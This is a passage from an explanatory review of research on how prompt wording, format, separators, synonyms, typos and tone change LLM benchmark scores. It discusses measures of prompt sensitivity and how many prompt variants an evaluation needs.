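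Under local variance, a question the model always gets wrong counts as perfectly stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports a conditional version, restricted to questions the model answers correctly in at least one wording. Leaving out question 4 raises the figure for each grid from 0.125 to 0.167. Which questions qualify depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to answer correctly.

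The thesis then defines two spans:

$$\text{local span}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big(\max_j y_{ij}-\min_j y_{ij}\Big)$$

$$\text{global span}=\max_j\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{ij}\Big)-\min_j\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{ij}\Big)$$

Local span is the gap between a question's scores under its best and worst wordings, averaged over questions. Global span averages each wording's scores over questions first and then takes the gap between the best and worst wordings, so it is the same as the spread. Global span can never exceed local span. Choosing the best wording separately for each question gives an average score at least as high as using any single wording for all of them, and choosing the worst separately gives an average at least as low as the worst single wording does. Local span is the gap between these two averages.

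The local span is 50 points in both grids, but the global span is zero in Grid A and 50 points in Grid B. Sadrieh defines the interaction fraction as one minus the ratio of global to local span. It is 100% in Grid A, where the best wording depends entirely on the question, and 0% in Grid B, where the same wordings are best for every question that wording affects.

Sadrieh calculated this fraction for 11 tasks and four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, using five to 15 templates per task. The average was 54%, so comparing the best and worst templates would, on average, have missed more than half of the gap that wording caused on individual questions. The fraction varied widely by task. It was between 73% and 90% for most models on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence supports another, and between 7% and 21% on HellaSwag, where models choose an ending for a passage and a few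 templates did consistently badly.

Sadrieh's interaction fraction of 54% is the part of the best-to-worst gap that a fixed ranking of templates does not explain. It is not a share of variance. In Grid B, for example, the interaction fraction is 0%, even though interaction accounts for half of the within-question variance.

Random variation can also produce a high fraction. If marks flipped at random, nearly every question would have a best and a worst wording, but the wordings' averages over a long test would hardly differ, so the fraction would be close to 100%. Sadrieh used greedy decoding, which removes most sampling randomness, but the fraction still can't show whether a question does better in one template for an identifiable reason.

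The models were also small ones that Sadrieh had trained further, and the larger ones had lower fractions. In the Qwen family, the average fell from 65.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 40.5% with 8 billion. In the Llama family, it fell only from 56.8% to 53.4% (the thesis's text gives 50, but its table gives 53.4). The 54% figure may therefore not hold for today's leading models. Still, the finding makes it hard to defend reporting only each template's average score.

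### What each measure leaves out

The grids give a quick comparison of the measures that use only marks:

| Measure | Grid A | Grid B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, or global span | 0 points | 50 points | Changes that cancel out across questions |
| Score of the worst wording | 50% | 25% | The same, and how often users would write that way |
| Local variance | 0.125 | 0.125 | Whether the changes share a direction |
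| Brittleness score | 50% | 50% | Direction, and the amount of variance |
| Interaction fraction | 100% | 0% | The size of the effect |

Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Cao and colleagues which argues that performance on the worst wording is more informative than the average. A developer who can't control how people write may want this more cautious figure, because it shows how bad performance can get. But one unfair rewrite can decide the result, and the figure also depends on how it is calculated. The table uses the score of the worst single wording, which is the lowest-scoring column. Taking the worst mark in each row instead would give 25% for both grids, because only question 1 is answered correctly in every wording.

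*ProSA* (2024) introduces PromptSensiScore, a sensitivity score for individual questions that is useful for finding fragile ones. Like local variance, however, any measure that scores each row separately can't show whether two questions favour the same wording. The rows 1100 and 0011 get the same score because they contain the same marks in a different order.

All of these ignore what a wrong answer says. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object that a model may give the same wrong answer in every wording, or a different wrong answer each time, and get identical marks. Their index uses the probabilities of the answers. Let $r_j$ be the model's response to wording $x_j$, and $L_j$ the number of tokens in it. For wordings $i$ and $j$ of one question, the index calculates a difference:

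$$d_{ij}=\frac{\big|\log P(r_j\mid x_i)-\log P(r_j\mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

The question's sensitivity, $\psi$, is the average of $d_{ij}$ over every ordered pair of different wordings.

The calculation measures how probable the model's response to one wording would have been after another. The logarithm makes doubling a probability count as much as halving it, and dividing by $L_j$ keeps long responses from dominating. The POSIX index is the average of $\psi$ over all questions. Suppose a model answers "B" to two wordings of a question, with a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.6 after the other. Using natural logarithms, $\psi$ is $\log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41. Accuracy is the same for both wordings, even though the answer is much less probable after the second.

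POSIX doesn't use the correct answers, so it treats a change from right to wrong the same as a change between two wrong answers. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be high when two responses mean the same thing in different words. It also requires the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) proposes two measures for tasks where a model sorts items into classes. Sensitivity measures how much the predicted class of a single item changes between wordings. Consistency compares different items that belong in the same class, and is low when the model treats them differently. In the paper's illustration, three items belong to the class "Person". The predictions for two of them are correct under every prompt, while those for the third vary, so an engineer can see which item to investigate. Neither measure suits free-text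 questions, which have no set of classes. Low sensitivity isn't evidence of accuracy, because a model can predict the same wrong class for every wording.

For leaderboards, the order of the models may matter more than their scores. Romanou and colleagues rank six models before and after altering a test, and calculate the rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. If three models drop from 80%, 70% and 60% to 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation is still 1, although every score has fallen by 20 points. The correlation is also hard to interpret without knowing the gaps between the models, because if they score 70.1%, 70.0% and 69.9%, shifts of 0.2 points can reverse the order and bring the correlation down to −1.

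Spread also grows with the number of wordings, because adding a wording can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but can't narrow it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 2.1 standard deviations for four wordings and 3.1 for ten. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 6 points for a study with four wordings and 9 for one with ten, even though the model is equally sensitive in both. Standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is better for comparing studies.

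The problem can arise within a single paper. Romanou and colleagues report the range of scores for several kinds of alteration. Their word-level group contains six alterations, while the groups for padding, added context and paraphrase contain three each. Even if all the scores came from the same normal distribution, the range of six would be about 50% larger on average than the range of three.

### How many wordings are enough

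Most published scores come from a single template. Adding questions, the usual way to make a score more precise, doesn't reduce the error from having picked one wording out of many. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 70% over all reasonable templates, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who picks one template at random will typically be about 3 points off that average. Asking ten times as many questions in the same template would measure the model's accuracy on that template more precisely, but that accuracy would be just as far from the average.

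Averaging over $k$ randomly chosen wordings divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so nine wordings reduce a 3-point error to 1 point. If each of $n$ questions goes to the model once, the typical error in the estimated accuracy $p$ is approximately:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings. For the example this gives:

| Wordings | Questions | Error from wording | Error from choice of questions | Combined error |
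|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

In the last row, the evaluator collects 1,000 answers, the same number as in the first, but assigns each question at random to one of the nine wordings. This gives a good estimate of average accuracy. It can't show how rewording affects the answers to individual questions, because each question appears in only one form.

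The calculation assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the ones that matter. Nine paraphrases from one language model may be so similar that they provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires the variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Averaging over more prompts reduces the random error from wording, but not errors that all the prompts share, such as those caused by a faulty scoring method. The paper advises evaluators to try other scoring methods, models and temperatures, or to report how much the result depends on them.

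Comparing two styles requires several templates in each. If scores for templates in the same style have a standard deviation of 3 points, two randomly chosen ones typically differ by 4.2 points (3 × √2). A 4-point gap between one formal and one casual template may therefore have nothing to do with formality. With nine templates in each style, the typical error in the difference between the styles' average scores falls to 1.4 points.

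It also helps to test both styles on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the benefit for comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves about half of them has to beat another by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

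The same reasoning applies to wordings. Suppose a model answers 60 of 1,000 questions correctly only in the formal version and 40 only in the casual version. The formal version then leads by 2 percentage points. Comparing the versions question by question gives that lead a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 1 point. Treating them as separate tests, each with accuracy around 70%, would give a standard error of about 2 points.

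An evaluator who roughly knows the standard deviation across wordings can use the same square-root rule to estimate how many wordings a given precision requires. Pecher and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 points across one model's instruction prompts, so a single prompt would be accurate to within a point. Across the same model's minimal prompts they found 14.4 points, and the same precision would take about 200 prompts.

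A pilot study can supply the estimate. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which measures how often AI search engines mention a brand, uses ten runs for each of 128 combinations of engine, prompt and campaign. To find how many runs are enough, it draws 2,000 random subsets of each size from one to nine runs and checks the resulting estimates. An evaluator could do the same with a trial set of wordings. The paper also credits Lior and colleagues (2025), who developed the ReliableEval method, with formally deriving how many runs a reliable evaluation needs.

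Testing every template on every question takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, which tests only some question-template pairs and estimates the rest from results for the same template on other questions and the same question in other templates. On MMLU, it can accurately estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates with as many evaluations as it takes to test two in full, or 2% of all pairs. Sadrieh's finding suggests that individual results would often be hard to predict this way, because they depend so much on the particular pairing of question and template. The distribution of template averages is easier to estimate, since many of these pairing effects cancel out over thousands of questions.

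An estimate of the whole distribution is more useful than an average for anyone worried about rare failures. Suppose one wording in 20 makes a model do badly. Averaging over nine randomly chosen wordings reduces a 3-point error to 1 point, but the chance that the nine include a bad one is only 37%. An evaluator would need 45 wordings to have a 90% chance of finding one.

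## What format, word choice and spelling do to scores

Published estimates of how much wording affects scores range from less than one percentage point to nearly 100. Researchers have tested different prompt changes on different models, and many report only the gap between their best and worst templates.

### Early findings, 2021 to 2024

Some of the earliest evidence comes from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of those examples. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. Some orders brought models such as GPT-3 close to the best results then known, while others reduced their accuracy to chance. This happened at every model size they tested and didn't depend on one particular set of examples. An order that worked well for one model didn't carry over to another.

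To find good example orders without extra labelled data, Lu and colleagues had the model generate its own test items and compared the entropy of its answers under each order. Entropy is low when nearly every answer is the same, as when a bad order leads a model to call every film review positive. They report that this method gave GPT-family models a 13% relative improvement across 11 text-classification tasks. Four years later, *Order Matters* (2025) still describes orders that work well everywhere as difficult to identify.

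Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, fixed the examples and their order and varied only the layout. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that builds templates from interchangeable parts. In a field such as "Passage: {text}", the rules can change the label's capitalization, the colon and the spacing. They can also turn (A) into [A] or a Roman numeral. They never change the words of the label, so there is little doubt that the templates mean the same thing.

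Testing 320 templates on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers for a single task. The researchers' search program, FormatSpread, needs far fewer because it treats the templates like a row of slot machines with unknown odds. For each template $i$, it counts the correct answers so far, $S_i$, out of $N_i$ attempts. It then draws a plausible value for the template's true accuracy:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

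Here $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a starting guess. The program picks the template with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new questions, updates the counts and draws again. A template with 18 right out of 20 will usually get a higher draw than one with 10. A template with only two attempts has a wide range of plausible values, so it is still tested occasionally. The program uses half its budget to find the best template this way and the other half to find the worst by picking the lowest draw instead.

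This paper's best-known result is a 76-point gap between two layouts with LLaMA-2-13B, the most extreme case among 53 tasks and several models. With ten random templates per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, although a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 templates found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A wider search should find larger gaps, so GPT-3.5 was probably less sensitive to layout than the similar medians suggest.

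Layout could also change which model looked better. When one template put either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B at least 2 points ahead of the other, a different template put that model at least 2 points behind about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. The significance test accounts for random variation in which questions were chosen, but not for the choice of template.

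In *State of What Art?* (2024), Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested the wording of instructions rather than their layout. They collected paraphrases of the instructions for 39 tasks from three benchmarks and ran 20 models on them, 6.5 million instances in all. Different paraphrases led to very different scores and model rankings. *State of What Art?* recommends averaging over many prompts to measure a model's robustness, but comparing each model on its own best prompt when building a product, since the developer will tune the prompt anyway.

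### Thousands of templates, and a single character

These studies mostly varied one thing at a time. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five parts of a multiple-choice prompt together: the labels on the options, the characters between them, their order, the phrasing of the instruction and the number of worked examples (none or five). That gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 templates. The study applied these templates to 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and ran five open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. This produced a public collection of 250 million answers, which would cost over $25,000 to generate on rented machines.

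Each of the five parts affected scores even after averaging over the other four. For example, the choice of instruction changed Mistral's accuracy by 8 points. The best choices also differed between models. Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but third best for Mistral.

OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the template. HellaSwag questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 1% suggests that something was steering OLMo away from the correct answer. The order of the options may explain this, because one of the orders used puts the correct answer first in every question. With that order, a model that almost always picks the first option would score close to 100%, and one that almost never picks it would score close to zero, regardless of what they know about the questions.

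Habba and colleagues also show that a standard template can overstate a model's typical performance. On 35 of 57 MMLU subjects, Mistral's score with the original template was more than one standard deviation above its average across templates. If the original were a random pick from a normal distribution, that would happen on about nine subjects. Worked examples consistently reduced the variation, but a wide range of scores remained, and on a few datasets the examples made little difference. For some questions the choice of template didn't matter, because a model got them right in every template or wrong in every template.

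In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the questions and worked examples the same and changed only the character separating one example from the next. They tried 30 symbols, such as commas, hashes and line breaks. MMLU accuracy differed between the best and worst symbol by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. (These are full worst-to-best ranges, although the abstract gives the variation as "±23%".) They could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the symbol.

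GPT-4o had an even larger gap, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average over the 30 symbols was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark is about four standard deviations below the average and accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be just under 6 points, which is still large for a change of punctuation mark but much smaller than the 46-point gap.

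An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by separating examples with line breaks and telling the model which symbol separates them. Line breaks, a common choice, were among the best overall, and naming the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.2 points. Adding more examples is less dependable, since Su and colleagues found that the choice of separator still mattered. However, they cite a 2024 paper by Bertsch and colleagues in which models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to the order of the examples.

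### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested how word choice and sentence arrangement affect scores. Ordinary users make these choices when they write prompts, but few include five worked examples and a separator. The tests used no worked examples and a temperature of zero. The 23 models range from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters and include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

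The study uses MMLU and two benchmarks without answer options, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, models must find an answer in a Wikipedia passage. The study uses 1,000 SQuAD questions and scores the answers partly by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the answer key. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, and a language model grades the answers against 1,337 criteria that physicians wrote.

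| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with changed grammar | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1, out of 100) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonyms lowered scores more than grammatical changes did on all three benchmarks, but the difference was large only on MMLU. There, the loss from synonyms was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models, and the exception was a tiny model that already scored worse than random guessing. The abstract claims significant losses "across nearly all models and tasks". That is too strong for AMEGA, where the loss from synonyms was significant for only 9 of the 23 models.

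The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs swapped, and 0.87 means about 16 did. The synonyms therefore left the MMLU ranking almost unchanged, even though nearly every score fell. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano dropped from 8th to 12th place.

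Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. But part of the instability arises because the models' AMEGA scores are close together. Of the 23 models, 15 score between 34 and 40 points out of 50, while MMLU scores range from 13% to 86%.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested the widest range of changes, in eight models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. The changes fall into four groups:

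- Word damage covers typing errors, deleted common words, split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, and random runs of extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context means a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the grammar or whatever the model likes.

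The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group.

| Model | Accuracy on original (%) | Word damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
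| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models lost about as much accuracy as the open ones from damaged words, but much less from padding. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it raised the accuracy of two Llama models.

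The headline loss of about 21% in *Brittlebench* comes from a single result, for Llama-3.1-8B with quotation marks around the prompt. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is roughly chance level or below. The model may often have failed to give its answer in the form the grading program required, so the drop is weak evidence that quotation marks made it worse at answering the questions.

Reporting the most harmful change also makes the other figures look worse. Claude lost 6.5 points when each character had a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten spaces, which is a way hardly anyone types. Across all six kinds of word damage, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Splitting or merging words lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points, and adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 0.2. Typing errors lowered it by 4.3, but at the study's very heavy default rate. When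 the researchers varied the number of typing errors for two open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as errors accumulated, so an occasional slip should do much less harm.

GPT-5's results need even more caution because it ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. On the unaltered questions it scored below Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, so the results don't show how GPT-5 performs with the settings most people would want for a difficult question. Romanou and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on its ability.

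Personas, emotional phrases, merged words and all three kinds of paraphrase each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.8 to 5.7 points, while padding lowered it by less than one. The changes that caused the larger losses have little in common, so part of the loss may come from something the runs shared. The estimates are also imprecise. Resampling the six benchmarks to see how much the result depended on them gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5's 5.7-point loss from paraphrasing, and 0 to 1.5 points for Claude's loss.

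The researchers also combined changes, since real messages contain several oddities at once. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy by up to 45%, and the result depended on which change came first. This result comes from one small model that was already unusually sensitive to quotation marks.

Two further benchmarks required written answers. On HumanEval, where models complete Python code, word damage cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damage into their programs, for instance by writing a variable name with a space in the middle. A stray space or missing letter can change what code means, so this test hardly counts as a change of style. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama-3.3-70B's by 11.8 points.

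A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between models with similar scores, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, which were less than 2 points apart on average before any change. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for changes to spaces around punctuation, so these did little more than swap neighbours. Changes to quotation marks and line breaks reordered the models much more, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.67.

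Brittleness scores (the share of variance that comes from wording) were about half for most open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while question difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that harsher changes to the prompts would raise every score. The changes they used included heavy typing errors and runs of spaces, so the figure of about half for open models applies to those changes and is not an estimate of how much phrasing affects the answers an ordinary user gets.

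### Why synonyms hurt in one study and not in the other

Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms cost almost 8 points on MMLU, while in *Brittlebench* changing the vocabulary cost Claude 0.1 points and most open models less than one. The choice of models can't explain this, because two of them appear in both studies:

| Model | Loss on MMLU in Kostić and colleagues | Average loss on six benchmarks in Romanou and colleagues |
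|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | −2.7 (a gain) |

The benchmarks differ, but MMLU is one of the six, so that probably isn't the whole explanation either.

How the researchers made the changes seems more important. Kostić and colleagues had a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B replace words one by one in both the question and the answer options. An option is often just a name or a technical term, as in the Maslow question, so there is no surrounding sentence to clarify a substitute. Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing the question. They used GPT-4o, and annotators rated its rewrites highly.

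*Brittlebench* offers two other explanations for its small losses. Having a language model rewrite questions may make them easier by standardising their language, or models may do better with text that a model wrote. But a language model also wrote the synonyms that lowered scores in the other study, so neither effect can be enough on its own to protect a model's score.

Rewording can also improve results when it is designed to. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) trained models on specific types of paraphrase and used them to rewrite instructions. Average performance rose by about 6% on writing titles, completing texts and summarising.

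These results suggest that competent paraphrasing lowers most models' scores only slightly, while replacing established terms lowers them a lot. They don't show how much of the larger drop comes from rewrites that damaged the questions. To find out, someone would have to repeat the synonym test with the answer options held fixed and people checking every rewrite.

### Whether larger models or reasoning help

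Sclar and colleagues found that larger LLaMA-2 models were still sensitive to format, and Su and colleagues found that larger models were still sensitive to the choice of separator. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 29.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

Kostić and colleagues report that the effect of model size depended on the benchmark. When words were replaced with synonyms, larger models' scores fell more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). Changes to grammar also lowered larger models' scores more on MMLU (0.72) and less on SQuAD (−0.79).

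Guessing explains much of this. A model that scores 25% on a four-option test does no better than chance, so changing the wording can hardly lower its score. The next table therefore divides the points each model lost to synonyms by the points it had above 25%.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Loss from synonyms (points) | Loss as a share of points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
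| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, the larger models lose a slightly smaller share, so size no longer appears to be a disadvantage. SQuAD and AMEGA have no answer options to guess from, so a weak model can lose points on them from the start.

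The shares are also surprisingly similar for models of such different ability. If the synonyms had spoiled roughly a fifth of the questions, every model would have had to guess on about the same fraction of the questions it could otherwise answer. That would explain both the similar shares and why the MMLU ranking barely moved. But a shared dependence on familiar phrases could produce the same figures, so they don't establish how many questions were damaged.

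Reasoning before answering is the other obvious candidate. Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without instructions to reason step by step, using typing errors, deleted common words and extra spaces. Without step-by-step reasoning, these changes lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy went from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38. The benefit is statistically significant, but it removes only about 15% of the loss. (The paper gives 17%, which is the difference as a share of the smaller drop.)

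Reasoning made Claude more accurate overall, but its small benefit against damaged wording shrinks when measured by the relative increase in errors. Damaged wording raised Claude's error rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases.

GPT-5, acting as a judge, also rated the reasoning about two points lower out of 100 when the prompt was damaged, and higher-rated reasoning tended to go with correct answers. The comparison leaves out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer, which may be one reason Claude's accuracy is much higher here than in the main results. It also covers only one model and one way of prompting it to reason, so it can't rule out a larger benefit for models trained to reason at length.

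*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) offers a hint of such a benefit. The researchers asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed only "yes", "no" or "neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B changed their answers more. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the difference more to training and reasoning design than to size. But the five models also differ in age, developer and much else, so the data can't separate those causes. The study also can't measure accuracy, because opinion questions have no correct answer.

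The newest commercial models in these experiments are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. No model tested was released since mid-2026, so it is uncertain how large these losses are in current models. This is especially uncertain for GPT-5's successors, because GPT-5 was tested with so little reasoning.

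## Politeness, tone and signs of who is asking

People often choose a prompt's tone because they have heard that it works, whereas typos and stray spaces are mostly accidental. Some are polite to chatbots in the hope of better answers. Others follow Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who claimed in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", as Search Engine Journal reports. Such advice is only useful if the tone helps on most questions, or at least on questions that a user could identify beforehand.

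### Courtesy and rudeness

Yin and colleagues (2024) compared levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese prompts. According to the summary in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), impolite prompts generally lowered accuracy, very polite ones did not reliably raise it, and the best level of politeness varied by language.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) quotes results from a study by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-4's scores show no clear link to politeness. The study ranked eight prompts from the rudest (level 1) to the politest (level 8). GPT-4 scored lowest at level 3 (73.9%) and highest at level 4 (79.1%), while its scores at levels 1 and 8 were less than a point apart. If politeness itself drove the scores, the largest gap should not be between neighbouring levels.

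Dobariya and Kumar's own experiment had the opposite result. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, history and science, and put a phrase before each one. One very polite phrase was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude phrase was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered the set ten times in each of five tones, giving only a letter for each answer. Its average accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones.

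A 4-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. The paper's statistical tests make the gap look far beyond chance, but they compare runs that all used the same 50 questions. They show that GPT-4o would probably repeat the result on those questions, but not that the result would hold on others. If the very rude phrases corrected two wrong answers and spoiled none, a test that treats the questions as the sample would give a p-value of 0.5, because two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

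Even the original 50-question test gave a different result when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated it on GPT-4o in February 2026, in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*. Very polite prompts scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%, while neutral prompts scored lowest, at 80.4%.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) used more questions and many more repeats. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions on which people with a doctorate in the subject score about 65%. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt.

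The report counts how many questions a model answered correctly in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, and in at least 51. On the last of these counts, GPT-4o mini scored about six points higher with "please" than with "I order". This was the only significant difference between the two prompts for either model. GPT-4o scored about four points higher with "I order" on the same count, but that difference was not significant.

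Accuracy on single questions changed much more than accuracy on the whole test. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one prompt, and another question 63 points more often with the other prompt. Accuracy shifted by at least 22 points on twenty questions, half in each direction, so the shifts nearly cancelled out over the whole test. Meincke and colleagues could not say why a given prompt worked better on a given question, and the shifts are almost entirely noise from the wording.

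### Why small studies disagree

These shifts also help explain why two careful studies can recommend opposite tones. Even if the prompts made no difference to the other 178 questions, the 20 listed shifts would give the per-question gap between prompts a standard deviation of about 12 points across the test. If a researcher drew 50 such questions at random and repeated each one until sampling randomness had gone, the typical gap between the two prompts would still be 1.7 points (12/√50), although the true average gap is close to zero.

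With five tones instead of two, the gap between the best and the worst would average nearly 3 points, even if no tone were better in general. A second researcher with 50 different questions could find a gap of the same size in the opposite direction. Repeating the test on the same questions would not help, because the error comes from the choice of questions. Dobariya and Kumar's questions were easier than GPQA's, so the shifts on them may have been smaller, but a 4-point gap between the extremes is not surprising. With 570 questions, the typical gap between two prompts falls to 0.5 points.

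Dobariya and Kumar's larger test used 570 questions, ten from each MMLU subject. It added two tones, flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested the same four models on the same questions. This time the phrases were new and roughly equal in length, and the prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. Both experiments used ten runs for each tone. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy in each experiment.

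| Model | Lowest, May 2026 | Highest, May 2026 | Lowest, July 2026 | Highest, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Threatening, 79.3% | Neutral, 81.3% | Neutral, 87.8% | Rude, 89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Threatening, 71.2% | Neutral, 82.4% | Polite, 86.2% | Very rude, 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral, 89.4% | Threatening, 90.7% | Rude, 87.7% | Neutral, 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Flattering, 60.5% | Polite, 73.0% | Rude, 85.3% | Neutral, 88.3% |

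The neutral prompt went from best to worst for GPT-4o between the two experiments, and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No tone performed best across the models in either experiment.

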